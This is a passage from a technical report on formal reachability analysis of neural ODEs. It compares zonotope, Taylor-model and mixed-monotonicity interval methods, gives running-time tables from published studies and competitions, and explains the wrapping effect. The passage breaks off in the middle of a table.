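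The error can also grow with the dimension. The bound for each output is a sum over all n² pairs of variables, so it has 4 terms at n = 2 and 144 at n = 12. If the second derivatives and the widths of the set stay about the same size, the error set grows and the tool needs shorter steps or more splitting.

The n³ derivatives are avoidable. They arise because a general-purpose tool treats f as an arbitrary formula. With a single hidden layer, a tool could bound the linearisation error of each neuron separately and then combine the bounds using the absolute values of W₂. For h hidden neurons, this takes about 2nh multiplications, or 240 for n = 12 and h = 10. The combined bound may be looser, because it ignores that the neurons share the same inputs.

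### Keeping more terms of the approximation

Conservative linearisation treats the error as an unknown value in a box, although most of it is a predictable function of the state. In the example, the error near x* is close to −0.37(x − x*)². Wetzlinger and colleagues point out that a linearisation method loses this dependence even if it computes additional Taylor terms. Polynomialisation methods keep it, and CORA's version does so by representing reachable sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can store the quadratic term. Only the cubic and higher terms then go into the error box. However, the tool must bound n⁴ third derivatives.

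Taylor models keep the dependence in another way, by expressing each state variable as a polynomial in the n deviations from the centre of the initial set, plus an interval for the remaining error. The Julia toolbox JuliaReach uses them for nonlinear systems. According to Geretti and colleagues, it first computes a Taylor series in time whose coefficients are polynomials in the initial deviations, without an error bound. It then tests whether a guessed error interval is large enough. If not, it enlarges the interval or shortens the time step.

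A full polynomial of degree k in n variables has C(n + k, k) coefficients. The table compares this number with the numbers of derivatives.

| n | Jacobian entries, n² | Second derivatives, n³ | Third derivatives, n⁴ | Taylor-model coefficients per variable, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 | 126 |
| 8 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 | 495 |
| 12 | 144 | 1,728 | 20,736 | 1,820 |

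The polynomial degree affects computing time more than the choice of Taylor models itself. A polynomial in 12 variables has 13 coefficients at degree 1 and 125,970 at degree 8. In all the experiments discussed below, JuliaReach used degree 1 in the initial deviations and a higher degree only in time.

### Running times in the 2022 study

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues implemented their scheme in a tool called NNVODE, which uses CORA's methods for nonlinear neural ODEs. They ran it on a desktop computer and stopped any reachable-set computation that took longer than two hours. The results are for the tools as they were in 2022.

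One experiment varied the state dimension of the damped oscillator, whose ODE block has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. It compared zonotopes with polynomial zonotopes, using either fixed settings or settings that CORA adapts during the run. The times are in seconds.

| State dimension | Zonotopes, fixed | Zonotopes, adaptive | Polynomial zonotopes, fixed | Polynomial zonotopes, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
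| 2 | 34.0 | 574.5 | 201.7 | 654.0 |
| 3 | 146.4 | 4,205.0 | 1,573.9 | 3,440.9 |
| 4 | 441.0 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

Running times for fixed-step zonotopes grow roughly as n to the power of 3.7. This would fit a method whose main operations take between n³ and n⁴ multiplications, but three measurements are too few to rule out exponential growth. At n = 12, a run would take about seven hours under the power law, but about a month if the time tripled with each added variable.

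The timeouts give only lower bounds on how much each method slowed down between three and four variables. Polynomial zonotopes with fixed settings must have slowed down by a factor of at least 4.6 to exceed the time limit. The adaptive methods were already close to the limit at n = 3, so a factor of 1.7 or 2.1 would have been enough.

The slower methods gained little precision. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes gave the smallest sets, but the differences between the four methods are visible only in enlarged plots. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore used fixed-step zonotopes for all other nonlinear neural ODEs. They list the oscillator's layers as linear but ran the nonlinear methods on it, so it is unclear whether the label is correct. If it is, all second derivatives are zero and the running times mainly reflect the overhead of those methods.

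The six randomly generated GNODEs contain tanh, and the two ODE blocks in each have the same state dimension. The next table gives their running times in seconds for three levels of input uncertainty.

| Model | State dimension | Hidden neurons in the first ODE block | Uncertainty 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 2 | 2 | 57.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| S | 3 | 5 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 10.3 |
| M | 4 | 8 | 59.3 | 42.2 | 37.6 |
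| L | 4 | 8 | 61.8 | 41.0 | 72.9 |
| XL | 5 | 10 | 168.3 | 262.4 | 1,226.3 |
| XXL | 5 | 10 | 223.9 | 115.4 | 243.6 |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues conclude that running time depends most on the number of states in the ODE blocks and less on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Running times in the table generally increase with the number of states. At an uncertainty of 0.02, the two models with five state variables took 34 and 77 times as long as the model with two. But the models with more states also have more hidden neurons, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

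The XL and XXL models have ODE blocks of the same size, yet at the highest uncertainty XL took five times as long as XXL. Their random weights differ, which may make XL's dynamics harder to enclose. The smallest model's time of 57.0 seconds is also odd, since the same model took about 3 seconds with larger input sets. Start-up work in the first run could explain this.

### What changes the running time besides dimension

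Some of the study's other results come closer to changing one factor at a time. The following table lists four comparisons.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Running times |
|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral and nonlinear spiral, both in NNVODE | n = 2, ten hidden neurons, 10 s horizon, initial set | 7.3 s and 46.2 s |
| Nonlinear spiral (n = 2) and fixed-point attractor (n = 5), both in NNVODE | 10 s horizon, initial uncertainty | 47.4 s and 7.5 s |
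| Cruise control with the original car equations and with a tanh network in their place | controller, initial conditions | 14.9 s and 998.7 s |
| Cartpole in JuliaReach and in NNVODE | system, 2 s horizon, initial set | 35.5 s and 834.7 s |

The equations of the two spirals differ mainly in the tanh in the nonlinear spiral's hidden layer, which makes the analysis about six times slower. JuliaReach slowed down by a similar factor. The fixed-point attractor has more than twice as many state variables as the nonlinear spiral but took less than a sixth of the time. Its dynamics and analysis settings may both have contributed.

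The cruise-control comparison is the most direct evidence of how much a neural right-hand side slows the computation. The original equations of motion have only two nonlinear terms, one for the air drag on each car, which is proportional to the square of the car's speed. Replacing these equations with a learned network made the computation 67 times slower. The state dimension rose only from six to eight, too little to account for most of the slowdown if running time grows with the third or fourth power of the dimension. In both cases, the analysis proved that the car keeps a safe distance.

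Running time on the cartpole depended heavily on the tool. NNVODE took 24 times as long as JuliaReach and computed a larger, less precise set. GoTube, whose guarantee is only statistical, took 3,065.7 seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not state the dimension of their cartpole. If it is the usual version with 12 variables, NNVODE's 14 minutes are far below both extrapolations from the oscillator. The cartpole's initial set was very small, with an uncertainty of 0.0001, which keeps the linearisation error low.

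Running time also grows with the time horizon. For cartpole, doubling the horizon from one second to two raised NNVODE's running time from 404.3 to 834.7 seconds, as expected if each step takes about equally long. For the fixed-point attractor, quadrupling the horizon raised the running time only from 6.6 to 7.5 seconds.

Flow*, another tool based on Taylor models, solved the linear spiral in about four seconds but timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE in the comparison. One of these was the nonlinear spiral, so a large state dimension cannot explain the timeouts. The settings may have contributed. Flow* could raise the polynomial degree to 20 for the spiral, and the cartpole runs used degrees of 8, 20 and 30. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that they are not experts on every tool and tried about three to five combinations of settings for each. The tools' own developers might have obtained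 better times.

### Why linear neural ODEs are an exception

If f(x) = Ax + b, all second derivatives are zero, so the linear approximation is exact for a time step of any length and the tool has no linearization error to guess or add. It can go from time 0 to t_f with the single affine map x(t_f) = exp(At_f)x(0) + c, which transforms a star set exactly, apart from rounding. A reachable tube still requires an over-approximation between time points.

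Besides the MNIST classifiers with 676 and 1,690 state variables, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested a larger one with 2,704 and three small ones without convolutional layers. They analysed 50 images for each perturbation. The times below are averages per image in seconds, and the perturbations are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| State variables in the linear ODE block | All pixels, up to 0.5 | All pixels, up to 2 | 80 pixels, up to 2.55 |
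|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 16 (larger of two models) | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 676 | 13.95 | 17.58 | 1.94 |
| 1,690 | 176.5 | 293.8 | 21.45 |
| 2,704 | 1,064 | 1,736 | 234.6 |

The largest classifier took 1,064 seconds at the smallest perturbation. The random XL model, with five nonlinear state variables, took longer than that at its highest uncertainty. As the number of variables n quadrupled from 676 to 2,704, the time rose by a factor of 76, slightly faster than n³. However, the times cover the whole network, and the larger classifiers also have more convolutional channels. Perturbing only 80 pixels reduced the time substantially at the same state dimension, probably because the star sets then need fewer basis vectors.

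These ODE blocks are also simpler than their size suggests. Each of the three large blocks passes its state through a hidden layer of ten linear neurons, so A = W₂W₁, where W₁ has only ten rows. The matrix exponential can then be written as

exp(At) = I + W₂ (∫₀ᵗ exp(W₁W₂s) ds) W₁,

and the matrix W₁W₂ inside the integral is only 10 × 10. The block can change differences between states in at most ten directions, however many state variables it has. The classifiers therefore show that star sets can handle large vectors, but they are not a test of dynamics that are complex in hundreds of dimensions.

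A user might try to use the exception by training a linear model. In the cruise-control problem, a learned linear plant reduced the running time from 998.7 to 0.86 seconds, and the safety proof still succeeded. However, that proof is for the linear model, and it applies to the real car only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, developers run their own reachability tools on shared benchmarks, which avoids some of the problems with settings in the 2022 comparison. The table gives the running times that Geretti and colleagues report for CORA and JuliaReach in 2025. None of the systems is a neural ODE, but the tools handle them with the same kind of time steps they use for neural ODEs.

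| System | State variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson chemical reaction, three parameter settings | 3 | 138 to 321 s | 69 to 3,810 s |
| Coupled van der Pol oscillators | 5, one of them a constant parameter | 526 s | 1.5 s |
| Laub–Loomis, smallest initial set | 7 | 9.1 s | 5.5 s |
| Laub–Loomis, initial set ten times as wide | 7 | 242 s | 5.1 s |
| Car following a planned path | 10 | 150 s | 168 s |
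| Power system | 15, plus algebraic equations | 311 s | not supported |

Running times do not always increase with state dimension. The chemical reaction has only three variables but combines very fast and very slow changes, so the tools must take thousands of steps. For the Laub–Loomis model, CORA was 27 times slower on the wider initial set and had to switch from linearisation to polynomialisation. For the van der Pol oscillators, CORA had to split the initial set into 13 parts.

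In a larger model, bounding the linearisation error is the part of the time step worth simplifying, as the power system example shows. CORA's developers divided the system into two subsystems to compute this bound, but propagated the sets through the complete system because dividing the whole analysis would have lost too much information about how the subsystems affect each other.

Times from different years are hard to compare. For the car, CORA used the same method, time step and zonotope order in 2023 and 2025, but its reported time rose from 36 to 150 seconds. The 36-second figure comes from Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2023), in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report*. They note that CORA ignored rounding errors, which JuliaReach included in its bounds. CORA's results were therefore sound only in exact arithmetic.

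A separate category covers neural networks that control a physical system. In most of its benchmarks, the network updates the control signal at fixed intervals, and the signal stays constant in between. Unlike in a neural ODE, the equations that the tool linearises in each time step then do not contain the network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that CORA verified a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 33.4 seconds. The quadrotor's controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so CORA has to pass a set through the network only 50 times in the five-second scenario.

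Some smaller systems in this category took longer. A cartpole with four state variables took 227.2 seconds, and CORA could verify it only after its developers reduced the initial set to 40% of its width in each variable. A spacecraft docking problem also has four variables, and its equations of motion are linear, but CORA returned no verdict after 95 seconds because the computed set became too large. The simulated trajectories, however, looked stable.

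A robot navigation task with four state variables shows the effect of the network's weights most clearly. CORA verified two controllers for it, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It needed 411.6 seconds and repeated splitting for the controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It took 2.3 seconds for the other, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points to make it more robust.

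## How does an interval method bound a neural ODE, and what does it cost?

The zonotope tools described so far bound a new linearisation error in every time step. Interval methods can avoid this by using mixed monotonicity. A tool bounds the Jacobian of f once, uses the bounds to build a differential equation with 2n variables, and simulates it once. At the end, the first n variables are the lower bounds of the box and the other n are the upper bounds.

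### When two simulations are enough

Consider the neural ODE

x₁' = −x₁ + tanh(x₂), x₂' = −x₂ + tanh(x₁),

with an initial box in which x₁ lies between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. The derivative of x₁' with respect to x₂ is the slope of tanh, which is always positive, and the same holds for x₂' and x₁. A higher value of one variable therefore always pushes the other one up. If one trajectory starts at or below another in both variables, it stays at or below it, and a system with this property is monotone.

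Every starting point in the box lies between the lower corner (0, 0.5) and the upper corner (0.5, 1), so every trajectory stays between the two that start at these corners.

| Time | Trajectory from the lower corner | Trajectory from the upper corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| 0.5 | (0.149, 0.339) | (0.581, 0.804) |
| 1 | (0.206, 0.278) | (0.600, 0.697) |

At time 1, the box runs from 0.206 to 0.600 in x₁ and from 0.278 to 0.697 in x₂. This is the smallest sound box, because both of its defining corners are reachable states.

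*TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019) extends this to systems that become monotone once some of the variables change sign. The toolbox searches for such a sign pattern, and if it finds one, two simulations again give the smallest possible box.

### The decomposition function

In most neural ODEs, the off-diagonal Jacobian entries have no such pattern, and some of them change sign from one state to another. Coogan, in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, explains how to split f into an increasing and a decreasing part in this case. The split takes the form of a decomposition function g(x, y), which depends on two state vectors and satisfies three conditions:

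- g(x, x) = f(x) for every state x.
- gᵢ(x, y) does not fall when any xⱼ with j ≠ i rises.
- gᵢ(x, y) does not rise when any yⱼ rises.

Suppose the entry ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ lies between aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ everywhere in some region. TIRA then builds gᵢ from fᵢ by applying one of two rules to each variable j ≠ i.

| Midpoint of aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ | Value that fᵢ receives for variable j | Term added to fᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| zero or positive | xⱼ | max(0, −aᵢⱼ)·(xⱼ − yⱼ) |
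| negative | yⱼ | max(0, bᵢⱼ)·(xⱼ − yⱼ) |

For variable i itself, fᵢ takes xᵢ as input and there is no added term. If an entry never changes sign, its added term is zero. Otherwise, the term shifts the derivative just far enough to keep it from changing sign. All added terms are zero when x = y, so the first condition holds.

For an example with an uncertain sign, change the first equation to x₁' = −x₁ + tanh(x₂) − 0.5x₂. Trajectories that start in the square between 0 and 1 never leave it, because f does not point outwards on any side. Within the square, the derivative of x₁' with respect to x₂ falls from 0.5 at x₂ = 0 to slightly below −0.08 at x₂ = 1. With a = −0.081 and b = 0.5, the midpoint is positive, so

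g₁(x, y) = −x₁ + tanh(x₂) − 0.5x₂ + 0.081(x₂ − y₂).

The tool then simulates the embedding system

lo' = g(lo, hi), hi' = g(hi, lo),

where lo starts at the lower corner of the initial box and hi at the upper corner. In the monotone example, g(x, y) = f(x), so the embedding consists of the two separate simulations in the table above. In the modified example, lo and hi influence each other. With the same initial box, the lower bound of x₁ starts to rise at a rate of 0.462 − 0.25 − 0.081 · 0.5 = 0.172. The slowest actual rate on the left side of the box is 0.212, so the shift makes the bound rise too slowly and the box becomes wider than necessary.

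### Why no trajectory escapes

Suppose that a trajectory z starts inside the box and later reaches the lower bound of variable i. At that moment zᵢ = loᵢ, and all other variables are still within their bounds. Then

zᵢ' = gᵢ(z, z) ≥ gᵢ(lo, z) ≥ gᵢ(lo, hi) = loᵢ'.

The first inequality holds because going from z to lo lowers only variables other than i, which cannot raise gᵢ. The second holds because going from z to hi raises the second argument, which also cannot raise gᵢ. The trajectory is therefore rising at least as fast as the bound. The same argument works for the upper bound. The second condition can leave out j = i because the comparison only matters when zᵢ and loᵢ are equal.

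This sketch omits the case where the two rates are equal. Coogan's proof covers it by ordering pairs of states. The pair (lo, hi) comes before (z, z) if z lies in the box, and the embedding preserves this order. When the two halves of a pair are equal, each half follows the original equation.

The method needs f to be Lipschitz continuous and every off-diagonal Jacobian entry to have a finite upper or lower bound. The trajectories lo and hi must also stay in the region where the Jacobian bounds hold. Coogan warns that the embedding can leave a region that the original system never leaves. Sayed and colleagues bound the Jacobian over a reachable tube in TNODEV, but their three-step description of the method doesn't include a check that the embedded box stays inside that tube. A tool could add this check and enlarge the region whenever it fails.

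The embedding can also prove safety for unlimited time. If no component of lo is falling and no component of hi is rising at the start, the system can never leave the initial box. This holds in the first example for the square between 0 and 1, because its lower corner is at rest and both variables of the upper corner fall at a rate of 0.238. Checking this condition takes one evaluation of g, whereas testing whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-hard.

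### The computation in one call

The table counts the main quantities for a network with n inputs, n outputs and one hidden layer of h = 10 neurons.

| Quantity | Formula | n = 12 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that describe the box | 2n | 24 | 200 |
| Bounds on the n² Jacobian entries | 2n² | 288 | 20,000 |
| Multiplications to evaluate f | 2nh | 240 | 2,000 |
| Multiplications to evaluate the embedding | about 2n²h | 2,880 | 200,000 |

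General-purpose zonotope tools bound n³ second derivatives in every step, while this method bounds n² first derivatives once per call. However, the solver evaluates the embedding many times, and each evaluation can take about n times as long as evaluating f, because the network may need a separate pass for each of the 2n components. Separate passes are needed when each gᵢ combines lo and hi differently. Coogan describes the growth as "apparently" linear in the dimension, because the embedding only doubles the number of variables. For a fully connected network, the work per variable also grows, so the total work is quadratic in n, or cubic if h grows with n.

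Meyer and colleagues timed the method on a road traffic model in which each state variable is the density of vehicles on one road. On a laptop, the method took 0.050 seconds for 3 roads and 4.4 seconds for 99, which is 88 times as long for 33 times as many variables. The model is not a neural ODE, and the times exclude computing the Jacobian bounds, which the developers supplied themselves.

Meyer and colleagues also ran CORA on a smoothed version of the three-road model. After five hours, it had reached only 18.3 seconds of the 30-second horizon, because the large initial set forced it to keep splitting. They acknowledge that better settings might have helped.

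### Where the first tube comes from

The method needs Jacobian bounds over a region that contains the reachable tube, and finding such a region is itself a reachability problem. A loose region makes the shifts larger than necessary. Coogan gives an example with x₁' = x₂² + 2 and x₂' = x₁, where both variables start between −0.5 and 0.5. If the region allows x₂ to range from −5 to 5, the derivative 2x₂ ranges from −10 to 10, and the shift is 10. Over the example's 0.25 time units, x₂ stays between −0.8 and 0.8, and a region with those bounds would need a shift of only 1.6.

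TNODEV is an interval tool, but it first needs a tube from CORA, a zonotope tool. Sayed and colleagues count one reachability call as one bounding of the Jacobian, one assembly of the shifts and one integration in 2n dimensions, which leaves out computing the tube. On the nonlinear spiral, they report 0.30 seconds for TNODEV and 24.99 seconds for CORA, but they do not state whether the 0.30 seconds include computing the tube. If they do, CORA must have used much coarser settings for the tube than for the comparison. Otherwise, a user without a tube has to wait longer than 0.30 seconds.

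The timing table in the slides for their 2025 study doesn't answer this question either. It gives 0.66 seconds for the single-step interval method on the spiral, but no separate time for the tube.

The cartpole results suggest that TNODEV does not compute a detailed tube for every call. With its simplest splitting rule, it made 2,037 calls in 2.73 minutes on a 16-core processor, or one every 0.08 seconds. It could reuse the tube for the whole initial set, which contains the tubes for all its parts. One CORA run would then be enough for all the calls, although smaller tubes would give tighter Jacobian bounds.

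Some neural ODEs do not need a tube. In the fixed-point attractor, f(x) = τx + W tanh(x), so the derivative of fᵢ with respect to another variable xⱼ is Wᵢⱼ times the slope of tanh at xⱼ, which is always positive. The derivative therefore has the same sign as Wᵢⱼ in every state, so all shifts are zero and the embedding does not depend on the tube CORA returns.

In a network with a hidden layer, such as the spiral, each Jacobian entry is a sum over hidden neurons, and its terms may have different signs. Since the slope of tanh still lies between 0 and 1, the sum of the negative products (W₂)ᵢₗ(W₁)ₗⱼ is a lower bound on the entry everywhere, and the sum of the positive ones is an upper bound. A tool could use these bounds without CORA, but the shifts would usually be larger.

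### Errors of the numerical solver

The proof applies to the exact solution of the embedding system, but both tools compute an approximate one, so their results are sound only up to solver error. Meyer and colleagues integrate with Runge–Kutta methods and write that TIRA currently neglects the resulting errors. Sayed and colleagues say that a numerical solver integrates the embedding once, and they give no error bound in their description of the method.

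In the monotone example, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method with two steps of 0.5 returns 0.2787 as the lower bound of x₂ at time 1. The exact trajectory from the lower corner ends at 0.2777, so the computed box misses a reachable state. Practical solvers take smaller steps and make much smaller errors, which matter only when a safety check passes by a similarly small margin. But a box without an allowance for these errors is not a formal proof.

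A validated solver would close this gap, because it returns an interval guaranteed to contain the exact solution. Meyer and colleagues mention two such solvers, DynIBEX and VNODE-LP, as candidates for a future comparison with TIRA. The embedding should suit these solvers well, since it starts from a single point in 2n dimensions instead of a large set.

### Bounds taken directly from the network

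Instead of bounding the Jacobian, one can build an embedding from the tightest possible decomposition function, which Coogan also describes. This function sets the rate of change of loᵢ to the smallest value of fᵢ over the face of the current box where xᵢ = loᵢ, and that of hiᵢ to the largest value over the opposite face. These values often have no closed formula. Where a formula exists, its number of cases usually grows exponentially with the dimension.

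A simpler approximation uses an inclusion function, which takes a box of inputs and returns a box that contains every possible output. *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) obtains an inclusion function for the controller from existing network verification algorithms. It combines this with a decomposition function for the plant to form an embedding system, then uses that system to compute a box that bounds the reachable states.

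*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes this approach with CROWN, an algorithm that bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of its input. In a neural ODE, the network is f itself, so a tool could apply such bounds directly to the faces of the current box. The tool would not need a tube in advance, but it would have to bound the network again at every solver step.

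The choice of bound matters in the modified example. The next table gives the initial rate at which the lower bound of x₁ rises under each method. A higher rate gives a tighter box.

| Method | Initial rate of the lower bound of x₁ |
|---|---|
| Tightest decomposition function | 0.212 |
| Linear lower bound on tanh between x₂ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 | 0.212 |
| Jacobian bounds over the square between 0 and 1 | 0.172 |
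| Separate intervals for tanh(x₂) and 0.5x₂ | −0.038 |

Separate intervals do worst because they combine the smallest tanh(x₂), at x₂ = 0.5, with the largest 0.5x₂, at x₂ = 1, and no single state has both values. The linear bound keeps the dependence on x₂ and loses no precision here, although it generally loses some in larger networks.

Mixed monotonicity can also produce the network bounds. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) applies it to every sequence of consecutive layers in a feedforward network and intersects the resulting boxes. The method handles any Lipschitz continuous activation function. To add a new one, a user supplies the function, its derivative and the points where the derivative is smallest and largest.

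### Growth bounds and sampled-data mixed monotonicity

TIRA offers two more interval methods for continuous time. The growth-bound method simulates only the centre of the initial box and bounds how far other trajectories can move away from it. It needs a matrix C whose diagonal entries are upper bounds on the Jacobian's diagonal entries, and whose off-diagonal entries are upper bounds on the absolute values of the Jacobian's off-diagonal entries. If the initial half-widths are r, the half-widths at time t are exp(Ct)r. For the monotone example, C has −1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so the half-widths stay at 0.25. The final box is 0.5 wide in both variables, compared with 0.39 and 0.42 for the smallest box. Taking absolute values discards the signs of the off-diagonal entries, but the method scales well and took 0.37 seconds on the 99-road model.

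Sampled-data mixed monotonicity bounds the sensitivities, which are the derivatives of the final state with respect to the starting state. If the bounds establish the sign of every sensitivity, those signs determine which corners of the initial box give the smallest and largest final values of each variable. The method then needs at most 2n ordinary simulations to compute the smallest possible box. In the 45-degree rotation from the start of the report, x₁ ends at 0.71 times its starting value minus 0.71 times that of x₂, so the corner (1, −1) gives the exact maximum of 1.41. The continuous-time embedding returns a wider box for this system because it encloses the rotating set in a box at every moment.

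Bounding the sensitivities is the hard part. TIRA can derive them from Jacobian bounds by interval arithmetic, which is sound but often very loose. On the 99-road model, this step took 332 of the method's 338 seconds. The toolbox can instead estimate the bounds from sample trajectories and then search for initial states that violate them. Meyer and colleagues found these estimates much tighter, but did not run this version on the 99-road model. The estimates also come without a guarantee, and the number of samples needed for a decent estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

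### Propagating only the faces

An n-dimensional box has 2n faces, each with one variable fixed. Sayed and colleagues bound the reachable set of each face separately, then take the smallest box around the 2n results. This box is sound because the solution map is a homeomorphism (invertible and continuous in both directions), so it sends boundary to boundary, and a box that contains the whole boundary of a bounded set also contains everything inside.

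The argument relies on invertibility. It would fail for an ordinary network layer that can fold its input, because an interior point could land outside the images of all the faces.

When each face of the box is bounded separately, the number of calls grows linearly with the dimension. With continuous-time mixed monotonicity, the spiral's four faces took 2.84 seconds, compared with 0.66 seconds for the full box. The fixed-point attractor's ten faces took 7.06 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds for the full box. If each call takes time proportional to n², the total time grows as n³.

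Each face has no width in one variable, which can tighten its result. This removes one of the two uncertain variables in two dimensions, but only one of twelve in 12 dimensions. In the experiments, the method roughly halved the area of the spiral's box and left the area of the attractor's box unchanged.

### Billions of variables

PIRK, a parallel tool for interval reachability that Devonport, Khaled and colleagues presented in 2020, has handled general nonlinear systems with up to 4 billion state variables. A box in that many dimensions consists of 8 billion numbers, or 64 gigabytes in standard double precision. The full Jacobian would have 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or even to bound one by one. Computation at this scale is possible only if the system has a simple structure, for example if each variable's rate depends on just a few others. In the traffic model, each rate depends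 on at most four roads, so the number of nonzero Jacobian entries grows linearly with n. Separate processors can then compute different components of the embedding in parallel.

A fully connected network has no such structure. Sayed and colleagues applied mixed monotonicity to the linear ODE blocks of the two MNIST classifiers, which have 676 and 1,690 state variables. When all pixels could change, the method verified no image within their limits. It took about 26 minutes per image when only one pixel could change. They attribute the failure to the wrapping effect in a large, densely coupled system and used a matrix exponential for these blocks instead.

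## Why do boxes lose so much precision on some systems and none on others?

Interval methods lose precision for three reasons. A box cannot closely fit a tilted or curved reachable set. A method that repeatedly encloses the set in a box also carries the excess of each box into the next, and this wrapping effect is behind the failed MNIST runs. Uncertainty about the signs of the Jacobian's entries widens the bounds further. Interval methods still compute the smallest possible box for some systems, but for others the box grows exponentially even though the true set shrinks.

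### The smallest box around a tilted set

The size of the smallest box around an affine image Mx + c depends on the absolute values of M's entries, as in the earlier formula for half-widths. If x_j lies in an interval of width w_j, moving it from one bound to the other changes output i by |M_ij|w_j, so the width of output i is

Σ_j |M_ij| w_j.

The largest and smallest outputs both occur at corners of the initial box, so no smaller box is sound. The box is exact if M only stretches, flips or swaps the variables, because the image is then also an upright box. Any other invertible M tilts the set, so the box includes corners that the system cannot reach.

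Boxes lose the most precision on long, thin sets. If a rectangle with sides 1 and 0.01 is rotated by 45 degrees, the box around it has sides of 0.71 and 51 times the rectangle's area. For a square rotated by the same angle, the box has twice the square's area.

This loss affects only checks that combine variables, such as the earlier one on x₁ + x₂ or the comparison of two scores in a classifier, because the smallest box still gives the exact range of each variable.

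Curved sets cause a similar loss for both boxes and zonotopes. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) reproduces an example by Eijgenraam with x' = 0 and y' = x², where x starts between −1 and 1 and y starts at 0. At time 1, the reachable states form the arc y = x², and the smallest box around it runs from −1 to 1 in x and from 0 to 1 in y. Boxes, zonotopes and star sets are all convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Any of them that encloses the arc must therefore contain (0, 1), the midpoint between its two ends, which differs from every reachable state by at least 0.618 in x or y.

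### How much a single rotation can cost in n dimensions

A rotation preserves volume, so any growth of the box is overestimation. The worst rotations for a cube come from normalised Hadamard matrices, whose rows are perpendicular and whose entries are all 1/√n or −1/√n. The absolute values in each row add up to n · 1/√n = √n, so every width grows by a factor of √n. No rotation can do worse, because √n is an upper bound on these sums for any orthogonal matrix, as Revol (2022) notes in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*.

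| State dimension n | Growth of each width | Box volume divided by true volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 3.0 million |
| 16 | 4 | 16⁸, or 4.3 billion |

A linear neural ODE can produce any of these rotations, since every rotation is the matrix exponential of some matrix. Large widening is also typical of rotations that aren't Hadamard matrices. A randomly chosen rotation of 16 variables multiplies each width by about 3.2 on average.

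The dimension only sets the maximum loss of precision, and the actual loss depends on how many variables contribute to each output. If a system with 16 variables consists of eight separate pairs and each pair rotates by 45 degrees, every width of the box grows by a factor of 1.41 and its volume by a factor of 256.

### The wrapping effect

The excess from a single box is often tolerable. But a method that uses each box as the initial set for the next step treats the box's unreachable corners as possible starting states. Revol calls this overestimation by simple shapes the wrapping effect, and adds that over repeated steps it can grow exponentially even when the exact set stays small.

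The problem is about as old as interval methods for differential equations. Ramon Moore's thesis on interval methods dates from 1962, according to Neumaier's *Taylor forms* (2002). *Interval analysis theory and applications* (2000) says the book that grew out of it dealt mainly with bounding solutions of initial value problems. Moore's *Practical aspects of interval computation* (1968) says the field aims for algorithms that automatically produce guaranteed upper and lower bounds on exact solutions. His classical rotation example shows how far apart such bounds can get.

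Zhang and Yap illustrate this with a square of width 0.1. Rotating the square by an angle θ and then enclosing it in a box multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is √2 at 45 degrees. Eight 45-degree turns bring the true square back to where it started, but boxing again after each turn makes the box grow by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16, to a width of 1.6.

Smaller steps usually reduce numerical errors, but here they make things worse:

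| Steps in a full circle | Angle per step | Growth of the width |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 72 |
| 360 | 1° | 480 |
| limit of ever smaller steps | | e^(2π), or 535 |

Four quarter-turn steps lose nothing because each one maps an upright square to an upright square. *Simultaneously Dissipative Operators And The Infinitesimal Moore Effect In Interval Spaces* calls the limiting case the infinitesimal Moore effect. Where it is present, the boxes expand for any small step, even if every step uses the exact solution, so a better differential equation solver cannot remove this expansion.

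Continuous-time mixed monotonicity corresponds to the last row of the table, because its embedding system keeps the set in a box at every moment.

### A spiral that shrinks while its box grows

The linear spiral

x' = −0.1x + 2y, y' = −2x − 0.1y

turns every state clockwise at 2 radians per time unit and pulls it towards the origin. A square of starting states keeps its shape, and its sides shrink by the factor exp(−0.1t).

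The rate of x rises with y, so the embedding uses the upper bound of y for the upper bound of x. The rate of y falls as x rises, so the upper bound of y uses the lower bound of x. This is Coogan's standard decomposition of a linear system into its positive and negative coefficients. Subtracting the equations for the lower bounds from those for the upper bounds gives the widths:

w_x' = −0.1w_x + 2w_y, w_y' = −0.1w_y + 2w_x.

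In the equations for the widths, the coefficient −2 has become +2. The opposite signs in the spiral make the state rotate, but with both signs positive, each width increases the other's growth rate. If the widths start equal, they satisfy w' = 1.9w and grow as exp(1.9t).

| Time | Side of the true square | Width of the smallest box | Width under mixed monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
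| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
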